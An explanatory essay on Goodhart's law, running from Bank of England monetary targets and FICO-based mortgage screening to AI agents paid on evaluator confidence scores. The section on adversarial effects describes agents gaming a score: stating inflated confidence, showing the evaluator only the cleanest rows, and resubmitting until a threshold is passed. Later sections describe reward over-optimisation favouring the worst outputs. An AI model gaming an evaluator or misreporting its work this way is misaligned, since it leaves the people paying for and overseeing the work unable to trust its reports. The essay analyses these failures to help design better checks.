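# Goodhart's law and AI systems that act on confidence scores

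## Confidence scores, verified delivery and Goodhart's law

Many automated systems release a payment or approve a request when the estimated probability that everything is in order exceeds a threshold. For example, a company might hire an AI agent (a program that carries out multi-step tasks on its own) to merge two customer lists and remove the duplicates. When the agent reports that it has finished, a second program reads the report and part of the merged file, then estimates a 0.93 probability that the agent did the job properly. The company pays for any score of 0.9 or more, so the payment goes out immediately, although no person has opened the file to check whether the duplicates are gone.

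Opening the file and counting the duplicates would be verified delivery, which means checking the outcome itself rather than signs that usually go with it. The 0.93 is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the actual goal. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, says that proxies, which often work well for a while, tend to stop working once somebody relies on them. It began in 1975 as a joke about monetary policy, and most people now know it in a wording that Goodhart did not write.

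### What the number means

A confidence score is a number that represents how likely a claim, prediction or piece of work is to be correct. These scores have four common sources, and a score of 0.93 means something slightly different for each.

Many models compute a probability while producing an answer. A classifier trained on past jobs assigns one to the label "complete". A language model assigns one to every possible next word, so an engineer can ask it whether the job is complete and read off the probability of "yes". The engineer can also ask the model to state its confidence in words ("about 93 per cent"). That statement is ordinary generated text and isn't guaranteed to match the probabilities inside the model, though reward schemes known as proper scoring rules can make the honest number the best one to state.

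An engineer can estimate confidence without access to the model's internals by asking the same question a hundred times and counting the matching answers. If 93 match, the confidence score is 0.93. This score measures consistency, and a model with a settled misconception will give the same wrong answer every time. In the customer-list job, the score came from a separate evaluator, which might be another model, a person or a set of automatic tests. An evaluator can score only the material it examines, and the agent that did the work often chooses that material.

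Lenders and health insurers also act on outputs that are not strictly confidence scores, such as a predicted number of days in care or a pass-or-fail result. These outputs raise the same problem, because a system that acts on them also doesn't check the outcome.

Whatever its source, a confidence score is only as useful as its calibration, which is how closely the stated confidence matches how often the claim turns out true. Suppose the evaluator gives ten merged lists a score of 0.9 each, and someone then checks all ten files. If nine are clean, the score was calibrated on those jobs. If only six are clean, the evaluator was overconfident, and a score of about 0.6 would have been accurate. Ten cases are limited evidence, though, because even if each file really has a 90% chance of being clean, independently of the rest, seven or fewer will be clean about 7% of the time.

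A calibrated evaluator can also be useless for deciding which jobs to pay for. If 70% of all jobs succeed, an evaluator that gives every job 0.7 is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't separate the successes from the failures. The scores alone also aren't enough to establish calibration, so someone has to open some of the files and check whether those jobs succeeded.

### Where the threshold comes from

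The threshold is the score at or above which a system acts without further checks. The company did not have to pick 0.9 out of the air. Write p for the probability that the agent delivered, B for what the company gains by paying if it did, and L for what the company loses by paying if it did not. Refusing to pay counts as zero. Paying then has an expected value of pB − (1 − p)L, which beats refusing when

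pB > (1 − p)L.

Collecting the terms in p gives p(B + L) > L, and so

p > L / (B + L).

If the gain is $10 and the loss is $90 (for example, the fee plus the cost of writing to thousands of customers twice), the bar is 90/100, or 0.9. The bar depends only on the ratio of loss to gain, so it is 0.5 when the two are equal and 0.99 when the loss is $990 and the gain is $10.

At p = 0.93, each payment earns an average of only $3 ($9.30 − $6.30). If the true delivery rate among jobs scoring 0.93 falls to 0.90, the average profit is zero. At 0.80, the company loses an average of $10 on every job it pays for. In the formula, p is the actual delivery rate, but the system has only the score and uses that instead. When the two differ, the system still pays according to the score.

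Suppose a check costs C and always reveals whether the work is good. The company can then pay only for good work, which is worth pB − C. This is better than paying without checking whenever C is less than (1 − p)L, which is $6.30 here. If checking takes a clerk half an hour, it costs more than it saves, and relying on the score is the sensible choice. But this threshold also depends on the score, because p comes from it. If the true probability is 0.80, a $7 check that seemed too expensive would have saved money.

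Besides being costly, verification can take too long. A mortgage lender has to decide this week but cannot know for years whether the borrower will repay. Some outcomes can never be observed. A bank that turns an applicant down never learns whether that person would have repaid, and a hospital that sends a patient home cannot see how the same patient would have done with another week in bed. Firms therefore have reasonable grounds to act on scores, and a well-calibrated score with a threshold derived as above is a sound way to do it. This method assumes that a score of 0.93 will correspond to the same probability next year as it did last year. An assumption of that kind failed at the Bank of England in the early 1970s.

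### A stable equation and what became of it

When Goodhart joined the Bank in 1968, economists were arguing over whether an equation could predict the demand for money (how much money people would hold) from incomes and interest rates. The Bank asked him to investigate. Goodhart (1997) recalls in *Whither Now?* that the answer in 1970 was a fairly stable relationship, both for narrow money (M1) and for broad money (£M3), which includes interest-bearing deposits. The Bank used this as one argument for scrapping the direct controls that had restricted the main banks almost continuously since 1939. If the equation held, the Bank could keep the money supply in check through interest rates alone. The reform, Competition and Credit Control, came in 1971 and also ended the cartel through which the big clearing banks fixed their rates.

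Within a couple of years the equation for broad money had broken down. The historian Duncan Needham calls the Bank's equations "spectacularly wrong in 1972" in *Financial Deregulation in the early 1970s* (2011). Over six months of 1973 broad money grew at an annual rate of almost 30%, and the increase was about £1,000 million more than the official forecast.

Goodhart (2014), in *Competition and Credit Control*, traces the failure to the gap between the interest companies paid on loans and the interest they earned on deposits. A British company could usually pay a bill either by running down its deposits or by drawing on an agreed overdraft, and its choice depended on that gap. Under the cartel the gap had stayed constant through all the years of data, so the equations could not capture its effect. After the reform, banks competed for market share by raising deposit rates while holding lending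 rates down. The gap narrowed, and companies borrowed more and kept their deposits. At times it turned negative, and a firm could profit by borrowing from one bank and depositing the money in another, a practice nicknamed the "merry-go-round". Loans and deposits both grew without anyone spending more. One of the Bank's control tools, a call for special deposits meant to restrict the banks' funds, narrowed the gap further and made the problem worse.

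Monetarist critics blamed lax policy. Goodhart accepts that there was a real boom, but claims that much of the growth in broad money was artificial and gave the Bank little information about the economy. The record partly supports him. In February 1971, before the reform, he advised the Bank to concentrate on M1 because he expected broad money to become misleading once the structure changed. The paper sent to the Treasury included only a muted version of that advice. M1 then stayed close to what the earlier equations predicted, while the relationship for broad money, which the reform had disturbed, collapsed.

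### The law and its wordings

Other countries had similar trouble. Central banks that adopted monetary targets chose the measure of money that had best tracked incomes. By 1975 many of the relationships between money and incomes had failed, and the ones the banks had chosen had failed worst. The governor of the Bank of Canada supposedly remarked, "We did not leave the monetary targets; rather they left us." In July 1975, at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney, Goodhart wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ...". *Goodhart's law* (2018), an encyclopedia-style entry in his own voice, describes this as a humorous, throwaway line based on "just some limited empirical observation".

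That modesty is fair, because the early 1970s also brought an oil shock and a property bust, which would have upset many equations. And if a central bank picks the best-fitting of several noisy relationships, it should expect the fit to worsen somewhat even if nobody changes their behaviour, because part of the good fit was luck. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) later identified this kind of selection as one of four distinct mechanisms. The British case remains the more persuasive evidence, because Goodhart could name the variable that moved.

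Goodhart's law is usually quoted as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This wording comes from *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), an article by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern on the auditing of British universities. She was following Keith Hoskin, as McIntyre (2000) notes. Hoskin had written a year earlier, in an essay on accountability, that "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure".

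The short version is easier to remember but has a different meaning. In *goodhart as epistemologist*, Davies objects to it with the example of a thermostat, which both measures and targets a room's temperature without making temperature a bad measure of how warm the room is. Likewise, a count of smallpox infections remains a very good guide for anyone trying to eliminate smallpox. On his reading, Goodhart's warning applies to quantities that merely accompany the thing of interest, and the remedy is to target the thing itself, as central banks now do with inflation. Davies grants that people can game a direct target too, but his distinction seems right, and it means that the original wording applies to confidence scores. Counting duplicates in the merged file measures the result directly, whereas the 0.93 is useful only because of a statistical regularity between scores and finished work.

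### Campbell, Lucas and the question of priority

Campbell's law and the Lucas critique express nearly the same idea and date from the same years. Campbell's law, named after the American psychologist Donald Campbell, holds that the more people rely on a quantitative social indicator for decisions, the more they will corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process it was meant to monitor. In one of Campbell's cases, which closely resembles paying on a score, a school programme in Texarkana paid outside contractors according to their pupils' gains on an achievement test, and the contractors turned out to be teaching the answers to questions on the final test. The Lucas critique, which the economist Robert Lucas published in 1976, applies even without misconduct. People take current policy into account when they decide how much to save, hire or charge, so a new policy changes their decisions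 and therefore the relationships that economists had estimated under the old one. The paper *Goodhart's law* describes the law as containing the core of Lucas's point but being rather more general, since authorities who have set a target want to claim success and may therefore overlook manipulation.

Judging by dates, Campbell has a better claim to precedence than Goodhart. He presented a version of his paper, *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), in Hungary in May 1974, fourteen months before the Sydney conference, and Jeff Rodamar has traced earlier formulations to 1969. Manheim and Garrabrant write that Campbell "arguably" has precedence. In *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (2020), Manheim writes without qualification that Campbell noted the problem first and that Goodhart noted it later and independently. Lucas acknowledged that his main point was not entirely new, according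 to *The Lucas Critique Revisited* (2013).

### What happens to the 0.93

In the customer-list job, the evaluator's score of 0.93 is informative only if agents delivered on roughly 93% of past jobs with about that score. Suppose they did, but the evaluator scored those jobs when no fee depended on the result. Now that a fee depends on the score, the people who build the agents have a reason to find out what raises it, whether or not that also improves the list. The company has automated its payments and may be reluctant to discover that it has been paying for bad work. If the delivery rate among jobs scored about 0.93 falls as a result, that is a Goodhart effect, a weakening of the link between proxy and goal caused by optimising or selecting on the proxy.

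A statistical relationship does not always break down when people act on it. Britain's equation for M1 survived the same upheaval that broke the equation for broad money, and a score may likewise keep its meaning for years after a threshold is set on it. The question is when acting on a score changes its meaning.

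## Four ways a threshold on a score stops working

Manheim and Garrabrant approach that question with a small model. A regulator (whoever sets the rule) cares about a goal G but cannot observe it, so relies on a metric M. The rule admits every case where M is at least a threshold c. For the company with the customer lists, G is how well the agent merged the list, M is the evaluator's score, and c is 0.9.

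"Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law" distinguishes four mechanisms that can break the relationship between a goal (G) and the metric used to measure it (M). Several often operate at once. Selecting for high scores is enough to produce regressional and extremal effects. Causal effects come from the regulator's own interventions, and adversarial effects come from other people's responses to the rule.

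### Regressional effects: high scores are partly luck

The simplest case is M = G + noise, where the noise is a random error unrelated to G. Suppose G and the noise both follow the standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), and a case has M = 3. Because G and the noise have the same distribution, each contributes half of the 3 on average, so the expected value of G is 1.5. With a more precise metric, the expected value of G is closer to M. For example, it is 2.7 if the variance of the noise is a ninth of the variance of G.

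This can make a company lose money by using a threshold. Suppose every job has an 85% chance of being good, and the evaluator's scores are spread evenly between 0.77 and 0.93. The scores are right on average, but only overrated jobs can reach the threshold of 0.9, and those jobs are still good only 85% of the time. With the gain of $10 and the loss of $90 used earlier, the company loses an average of $5 per payment, even though nobody has tried to game the score.

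Manheim and Garrabrant call this the most fundamental Goodhart effect because it affects every inexact metric. It is also the easiest to correct. A company that checks enough files will find that a score above 0.9 corresponds to a probability of 85%, and can stop paying on the basis of that score. In the normal example, the ranking also still holds, since a case with M = 3 remains a better bet than a case with M = 2.

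### Extremal effects: high scores come from unfamiliar cases

Selection can push cases into a range where the old relationship between score and outcome no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two versions of this extremal effect. In one, which they call model insufficiency, the metric is a simplification that fits well enough in the range where it was tested. They write the metric as M = G(s) + G′(s), where s is the state of the world and G′(s) is the error from simplifying, which may be tiny for ordinary cases and large for unusual ones.

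For example, suppose the evaluator judges a job by the length of the agent's report. In past jobs, agents delivered 60% of the time with a one-page report, 75% with two pages and 84% with three. A straight line through those figures gives scores of 0.61, 0.73 and 0.85, all within two percentage points of the truth. No report in the data reaches the 0.9 bar, but a four-page report does, because the line gives it 0.97. If the benefit of extra length is levelling off, the true rate might be 87% at four pages and 84% at five. The company would then be paying only for jobs outside the range of its data, and losing money at every length.

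The second version is a change of regime, in which G = M + x up to some value a of the metric and G = M + y above it. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is an instrument that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design limits, so wind damage above that speed no longer matches the readings. A confidence score can have the same kind of boundary. An evaluator that checks merged files only for duplicates will give a file with no rows a perfect score. Scores up to 0.98 might come from real work of varying quality, and scores of 1.00 mostly from empty files.

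Recalibrating on old jobs fixes a regressional effect but not an extremal one, because the old jobs include few or no cases from the range the threshold selects.

### Causal effects: the company changes what it measures

So far the company has only chosen among jobs, but it can also weaken its score by changing the process that produces it. Suppose skilled agents both merge lists well and write tidy reports, so skill improves both delivery and the score. If the company starts hiring only the most skilled agent, the delivery rate rises, but the score no longer separates good jobs from bad ones because the remaining differences in score are mostly noise.

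Intervening on a step between the goal and the metric can raise the metric without advancing the goal. If a good merge produces a clean log and the clean log earns the high score, a company that rewrites all logs into a template without warnings will raise its scores, but they will no longer depend on the quality of the merge. The most direct intervention is to set the metric itself. A manager who is tired of seeing a favoured supplier's payments held up might set all that supplier's scores to 0.95, much as a teacher might change a pupil's grades, which would leave the merged lists unchanged.

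Manheim and Garrabrant maintain that a causal Goodhart effect doesn't require a misunderstanding. Someone may have a correct model of wind speeds across a site and still invalidate it by building so many windmills that they slow the wind. Mateusz disagrees in *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, attributing every Goodhart failure to ignorance or limited computation. The ignorance may be about which variables cause which, the form of the relationship, or the distribution of the random part. On this account, the windmill builder's model was incomplete because it left out the windmills' effect on the wind.

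The disagreement is largely about what counts as part of the model. Mateusz's account is more useful in practice because it helps people look for the missing variable, such as the interest-rate gap left out of Britain's equation for broad money.

### Adversarial effects: other people respond to the rule

Adversarial effects need a second party with its own goals. In Manheim and Garrabrant's formal version of Campbell's law, a regulator's metric is the goal plus an irrelevant quantity X. Here X could be the polish of a report, which raises the evaluator's score but is of no use to the company. A provider who knows this can rank its jobs by profit multiplied by X and put forward the highest. If X averages zero, that ranking is uncorrelated with profit across all jobs. But the company admits jobs with high scores, which tend to have high X, and among those jobs the ranking is correlated with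 profit. The company therefore ends up selecting for the provider's profit as well as for good merges.

In that version, the company doesn't reward the provider for a high score. Once it pays the provider based on the score, the provider's goal becomes its old goal plus the company's metric. Manheim and Garrabrant call the result a cobra effect, after a supposed episode in colonial India in which the British authorities paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. Typically the agent (here the provider) changes some cause of the metric that the regulator (here the company) never considered because it had always been constant.

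Suppose the company keeps its threshold at 0.9, with the same $10 gain and $90 loss. At first 400 jobs pass, and providers have delivered 368 of them, or 92%. The company gains $3,680 on those jobs and loses $2,880 on the other 32, which leaves $800, or $2 per job.

Providers then learn what raises the score. Perhaps the evaluator gives higher scores to work submitted with a confident summary and a sample of rows from the cleanest part of the file. (If the score is the agent's own stated confidence, the agent can state a higher number.) Another 300 jobs pass, but providers delivered only 120 of them, and the company loses $15,000 on the 300. Over all 700 jobs, the delivery rate is 488/700, or 70%, and the company has lost $14,200, about $20 per job. Every one of the 700 scored at least 0.9, so the company couldn't detect the change from the scores alone.

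Raising the threshold to 0.95 might make this worse. An honest provider's score depends on its work and the evaluator's noise, whereas a provider that knows what the evaluator rewards can aim for 0.96. The higher threshold could therefore exclude more of the good jobs than of the bad ones.

Providers who may resubmit the same file can also pass a threshold without learning anything about the evaluator. With the evaluator whose scores scatter evenly between 0.77 and 0.93, a single submission has a 19% chance of reaching 0.9. If the evaluator's error is independent each time, the chance that at least one of ten attempts passes is 87%. Manheim and Garrabrant classify this kind of behaviour as a non-causal cobra effect, because the agent selects among outcomes without changing what causes the score.

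### What it costs to fake a score

People can respond to a threshold by improving as well as by gaming it. *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (2026) distinguishes improvement, which raises both a person's observable features and the underlying attributes, from gaming, which raises only the observable features. For example, a provider that hires better programmers to clear the 0.9 bar raises both its score and its delivery rate. People typically choose gaming when it is easier than improving, so the damage from a threshold depends heavily on how hard each is.

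In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight measured such costs in an experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya. A smartphone app recorded how participants used their phones, and a model used the records to predict characteristics such as income. In some weeks the researchers paid people to change a single behaviour, such as the number of texts they sent, to measure the cost of changing it. In other weeks participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app classified them as, for example, high earners. Some were told only about this reward, while others also received the exact formula and a screen with sliders that showed how much different behaviour would earn them.

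*Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026) reports that revealing the formula reduced the predictive performance of standard models by 23% on average, but by only about 8% for "robust" models, which take the cost of manipulation into account. The paper estimates this cost for individual behaviours, and its figure for making a call is about fourteen times its figure for sending a text. Its model of behaviour predicts that, when the rule for income is secret, the robust version has a very slightly larger typical error than the standard one ($3.58 against $3.57), but a clearly smaller error once the rule is published ($3.59 against $3.88). For a rule that predicted scores on an intelligence test, publication made almost no difference to either version.

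Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) study this problem in *Goodhart's law and machine learning*. They consider a model trained on honest data and then applied to people who can alter their inputs at a known cost. They propose changing the training data as people would have changed it under each candidate rule, then judging the rule on the result. This seems the right way to choose a rule, but it depends on knowing the cost of manipulation, which can fall. For example, software that writes a convincing completion report in seconds would make an old estimate useless.

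### Why the rare, large errors matter most

When the goal and the noise are both normal, a higher bar always raises the expected quality of the cases that pass. Other error distributions give very different results, depending on their tails, or how quickly the probability falls as errors get larger. A normal distribution has a light tail, so an error of ten standard deviations practically never happens. A power-law distribution has a heavy tail and occasionally produces an enormous error.

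*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) works out several cases in which the goal G lies between 0 and 1 and the metric is G plus an independent error. If the error follows an exponential distribution, raising the threshold increases the expected value of G up to a point and then has no further effect. If the error follows a power law, the expected value of G rises at first, then drops sharply, and ends up where it would be with no selection.

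Suppose the threshold is 1,000. The best possible case (G = 1) needs an error of at least 999 to pass, and the worst (G = 0) needs at least 1,000. Under the exponential distribution, that one-unit difference gives the best case the same proportional advantage however high the threshold is. Under a power law, an error of at least 1,000 is almost as likely as an error of at least 999, so the advantage almost disappears.

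*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) sorts such results into three regimes. In the benign regime harder optimisation still helps, in the weak regime it stops helping, and in the strong regime it does harm. Roughly, the regime is benign when the goal has a heavier tail than the error, and the outcome worsens as the error's tail gets relatively heavier.

A metric can correlate highly with the goal and still be unsafe for selecting the top few cases. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that, when errors are heavy-tailed, a metric with a correlation of 0.9 can safely select only about the top half of cases. Selecting the top 14% requires a correlation of 0.99, and selecting the top 1% requires 0.99995. These figures are only a rule of thumb. In one of their examples, where the goal also follows a power law, the harm starts at about the top one in four million, but the rule gives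 one in 256.

The tail rule also assumes that the error is independent of the goal. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop that assumption and find that light-tailed normal errors remain benign when the goal varies more than the error does. They also construct a case with a heavy-tailed error in which large errors accompany poor outcomes. In that case, the expected goal falls towards zero as the threshold rises, and it falls faster when the error's tail is lighter. Doubling the threshold cuts the expected goal to a quarter for one tail shape and to a sixteenth for a lighter one. The relationship between errors and outcomes can therefore matter as much as the size of the errors.

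Confidence scores cannot exceed 1, so they have no literal tails, but the same reasoning applies to the mix of cases at the top of the scale. Suppose 3,000 of 10,000 jobs score at least 0.9, and ten of those are the empty files with a perfect score. At a threshold of 0.9, the empty files hardly matter. But if only five other jobs score above 0.995, a company that raises its threshold to 0.995 will pay for fifteen jobs, ten of them empty.

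Maier and colleagues argue that developers of general-purpose AI can't know in advance which regime they are in, because nobody can write down the true goal precisely enough to measure the error. They consider the strong regime a plausible default. That conclusion goes well beyond the theorems, which cover particular families of distributions, and it is weaker for a narrow task. If a company can count the duplicates in a file, it can estimate the evaluator's errors by auditing randomly chosen jobs, although a small sample may miss the rare errors that matter most.

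### A good correlation and the worst output

Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, describes a language model with three possible outputs. It produces the first two 49% of the time each and the third 2% of the time. Their true quality, measured as the probability that the output is acceptable, is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. A flawed reward gives 60% weight to quality and 40% to an irrelevant feature, on which the outputs score 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0. The rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the worst output has the highest reward.

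This flaw is nearly invisible on the model's ordinary outputs. The third output is so rare that the correlation between reward and quality is about 0.88. A reward threshold of 0.6 keeps the first and third outputs and raises average quality from 0.74 to 0.88, but a threshold of 0.63 keeps only the third output, which has a quality of 0.4.

Gans's own concern is training. In his model, training on a reward multiplies each output's original probability by exp(r/λ), then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Here r is the reward, and a smaller λ means stronger optimisation pressure. His formula gives the following results.

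| λ | Share of outputs that are the worst one | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| No training on the reward | 2% | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 4% | 0.82 |
| 0.03 | 7% | 0.86 |
| 0.01 | 23% | 0.78 |
| 0.005 | 69% | 0.55 |
| Approaching 0 | 100% | 0.40 |

Someone who stopped at λ = 0.03 would conclude that the reward was good, and at that level of pressure it is. The average reward rises all the way down the table, so you can't use it to decide where to stop. This failure can also happen without an adversary, since the bad output was available from the start and training only made it more common.

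### How often proxies fail

Strathern's wording of Goodhart's law is false because it allows no exceptions. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) tested how often the pattern in the table occurs in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to collect a reward. They generated many small artificial tasks, such as finding a route across a grid, and gave each one a true reward and a series of proxy rewards. As they increased the optimisation pressure on the proxies, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. They describe the effect as "common (albeit not universal)". The percentage depends on the tasks and proxies they chose, so it isn't an estimate for real systems, but the experiments do show that optimising an imperfect proxy doesn't always end in a decline.

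*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that the effect of optimising a proxy depends on the measure, the available choices and the environment. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives a related formal result, which it calls Goldilocks' law. In its model, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises an imperfect reward causes a catastrophe unless the reward contains an astronomical amount of information about what people want. However little information the reward contains, some proxy improves on the present situation if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. The result guarantees only that such a proxy exists, so a company still has to find out whether its own score is one.

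Pressure to raise a score can make it more informative. In simulations, Björkegren and colleagues found that manipulation sometimes improves predictions, because the effort a person makes can provide information missing from the original data. For example, if the evaluator gave credit for a list of every pair of records the agent had merged, with the reason for each, a provider who had done the work could produce the list with almost no extra work, while one who hadn't would need to do most of the job to fake it.

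## Mortgage default scores and the sale of loans

American mortgage lending before the 2008 financial crisis is one of the best-documented cases of a score losing its meaning, because researchers have tracked the outcomes of millions of individual loans. The score, called FICO, summarizes a person's credit history as a number, nearly always between 500 and 800. It is a confidence score on an unusual scale. Fair Isaac, the company behind it, estimates the probability that the person will run into credit trouble within two years, then converts that probability to a number that is higher for safer borrowers.

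The FICO score predicts credit trouble, which can mean a bankruptcy or a single missed payment, whereas a mortgage lender wants to know whether the borrower will keep up a mortgage for decades. It also leaves out income and savings. Lenders used to fill these gaps with their own inquiries. A loan officer might learn that an applicant's job was at risk, or that an appraiser had inflated the value of the house. Economists call this soft information, because the officer can't easily prove it to anybody else. Hard information, such as the FICO score and the loan-to-value ratio (the size of the loan relative to the value of the house), is easy to verify and pass on.

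Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders, did much to give the score its authority. In the 1990s they released research linking about half of all defaults to borrowers with scores below 620, according to The New Republic's *Maybe Securitization Didn't Cause the Crisis*. Freddie Mac told lenders that a score below 620 was "a strong indication that the borrower's credit reputation is not acceptable". Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2007), in *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?*, a study that appeared in its final form in 2010, quote that guidance and report that rating agencies used the same line. So did nearly all the large subprime lenders whose rules they examined. (Subprime loans go to borrowers with a poor credit record, at higher cost.)

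### Why a lender that sells its loans asks fewer questions

A lender can keep a mortgage and collect the payments, or sell it. In securitisation, a buyer pools thousands of loans and sells investors the right to the payments. Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015) argue in *The failure of models that predict failure* that securitisation gives lenders a reason to make loans that look good on the characteristics they report to investors, even if other facts about the borrower are worrying.

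Suppose inquiries cost a lender $200 per application, and one time in twenty they reveal a borrower on whom the lender would have lost $20,000. A lender that keeps all its loans saves an average of $1,000 per application, so the inquiries are well worth making. With the same applicants and scores, the saving falls to $700 if the lender sells a random 30% of its loans and the buyers bear the losses on those. If it sells 85%, the saving is $150, which is less than the inquiries cost.

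Those percentages are close to the real ones. In the 2009 draft of their paper, Rajan and colleagues put the securitised share of new subprime loans at about 30% in 1997 and almost 85% in 2006. In their formal model, buyers can't fix the problem by paying less. They know that lenders have stopped asking questions, and they lower their price accordingly. But they can't see whether a particular lender made inquiries about a particular borrower, so a careful lender gets the same low price as a careless one. Buyers could typically return a loan that defaulted within three months, but this gave lenders a reason to avoid only the very worst borrowers.

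### A default model fitted on the wrong years

To test the argument, Rajan and colleagues used records of about 2.9 million subprime home-purchase loans from 1997 to 2006, all of them securitised. In their first test, the FICO score and the loan-to-value ratio explained 3% of the variation in interest rates in 1997 and 50% in 2006. Early in the period, borrowers with the same score and ratio paid quite different rates, presumably because loan officers knew other things about them. By 2006 these differences were much smaller.

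They then fitted a statistical model to about 267,500 loans from 1997 to 2000, when lenders still kept most of their subprime loans. The model estimated the probability that a loan would default within 24 months from its hard information (the FICO score, loan-to-value ratio, interest rate and type of loan), with separate estimates for borrowers who had fully documented their income and assets and those who had not. This probability works like a confidence score in reverse, since a higher number means less confidence that the loan will be repaid. Rajan and colleagues kept the model fixed and applied it to later loans. Subtracting the average errors they reported from the actual default rates gives the rates the model predicted.

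| Year of loan | Predicted default rate | Actual default rate | Shortfall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 12.0% | 16.0% | 4.0 |
| 2002 | 9.4% | 14.1% | 4.7 |
| 2003 | 6.9% | 11.9% | 5.0 |
| 2004 | 6.1% | 13.9% | 7.8 |
| 2005 | 6.4% | 21.1% | 14.7 |
| 2006 | 7.7% | 33.2% | 25.5 |

The market looked increasingly safe when judged by hard information such as credit scores. The average FICO score rose from 611 in 2001 to 639 in 2004, and the predicted default rate fell by half. The actual default rate fell by only about an eighth, then more than doubled. Loans from 2006 defaulted more than four times as often as the model predicted.

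The errors were largest for the borrowers a loan officer would have learned most about by making inquiries. They grew as the FICO score fell and as the loan-to-value ratio rose. Among loans from 2006, the error was about a third smaller for borrowers whose score was 70 points higher. When Rajan and colleagues refitted the model each year on all earlier loans, it underestimated defaults in 2006 by 20.1 percentage points for borrowers with little or no documentation and by 9.8 points for those with full documentation. In 2001 and 2002, the errors for the two groups had hardly differed.

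Falling house prices are a rival explanation, and they account for much of the error. Rajan and colleagues gave the refitted model the actual change in house prices in each borrower's state over the two years after the loan, which no forecaster could have known. The error fell from 8.3 points to 4.9 for 2005 loans, and from 15.1 to 6.1 for 2006 loans. The remaining error may still include some of the effect of the housing bust, because a statewide average doesn't show how far prices fell in the worst-hit neighbourhoods. But the bust can't explain the errors for 2001 to 2004 loans, because national house prices rose overall in the two years after lenders made them.

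The model predicted defaults well when lenders' behaviour stayed the same. When it was fitted on the earliest loans with little documentation, its predicted default rate for similar loans from 1999 and 2000 was off by about one percentage point, an error statistically indistinguishable from zero. Rajan and colleagues describe the later breakdown as an example of the Lucas critique, and warn that rules that use such models to set banks' capital have the same weakness.

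Even so, these results rest mostly on a trend. Securitisation grew between 2000 and 2006, but so did the share of loans with little documentation (from 24% to 44%) and the average loan-to-value ratio (from 82% to 87%). A more convincing test would compare loans that were made at the same time to nearly identical borrowers but differed in how easily they could be sold.

### Loans just above and just below 620

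Keys and colleagues thought the 620 line provided such a test. A borrower with a score of 621 is almost as risky as one with 619. But if investors were wary of scores below 620, a lender could expect to sell the 621 borrower's loan more easily, and would have less reason to check that borrower closely. Any sudden change in defaults at 620 would then measure how easier loan sales affected the care lenders took.

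"Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?" examined more than a million securitised subprime loans from 2001 to 2006. Among loans with little documentation, about twice as many had credit scores just above 620 as just below it, although the scores of the general population show no such jump. Interest rates, loan-to-value ratios and the average income of borrowers' neighbourhoods were nearly the same on both sides of 620.

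Borrowers just above the line defaulted more often than those just below it, although their higher scores should have meant slightly fewer defaults. Keys and colleagues put the difference at 10–25% of the average default rate, which was about 5%, so the gap was roughly half a percentage point to one point. Among borrowers with full documentation, the number of loans similarly doubled at a score of 600, but there was no difference in defaults. This fits the theory, because a lender that already has an applicant's payslips and bank statements has less to discover.

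Lenders might have chosen 620 for reasons unrelated to selling loans, so Keys and colleagues also looked at Georgia and New Jersey, which passed laws against predatory lending in 2002 and 2003 respectively. The laws made investors reluctant to buy local loans and rating agencies reluctant to rate them, and both states later relaxed them. While the strict versions applied, the jump in the number of loans at 620 shrank by about 95%, and loans just above 620 defaulted less often than loans just below it. Before the laws passed and after they were relaxed, the two groups defaulted at similar rates.

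### Who drew the line?

Bubb and Kaufman give a different history of the cutoff in *Securitization and Moral Hazard*. They argue that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac required lenders in the 1990s to examine applicants with scores below 620 more carefully, and that the rule spread through the software lenders used to process applications. On this account, lenders were following a screening rule, whether or not investors cared about the cutoff.

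A lender that never sold a loan could sensibly adopt such a rule. The expected loss from skipping a check falls as the score rises, so at some score the check stops being worthwhile, as with the merged customer lists. The lender investigates applicants just below that score and turns away some bad risks, but approves those just above it without investigating. Defaults will therefore jump at the cutoff even if the lender keeps every loan, so the jump is not evidence about the effect of selling them.

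The two accounts make different predictions about the share of loans that lenders sold. The main data used by Keys and colleagues contained only securitised loans, so they could count sold loans but not calculate that share. Suppose a lender makes 100 loans at 619 and sells 80, and makes 200 at 620 and sells 160. The number sold doubles at 620, but the chance of selling a loan is 80% at both scores, so the lender has no more reason to be careless at 620 than at 619. Bubb and Kaufman used data that also included loans the lenders had kept. They found that the number of loans and the default rate both jumped at 620, but the share sold did not. They add that the state laws can't be used to decide between the accounts, because the laws also restricted risky lending directly and, they estimate, didn't change the share of loans sold.

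Keys and colleagues replied that Bubb and Kaufman had mixed two markets, loans bought by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and loans bought by private investors. Only the private investors used the 620 rule, and they used it for loans with little documentation. Among those loans, Keys and colleagues said, both the share sold and the default rate jumped at 620. The published version of the reply, *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization* (Keys, Seru and Vig, 2012), argues that securitisation affected lenders through both the share of loans sold and the time it took to sell them.

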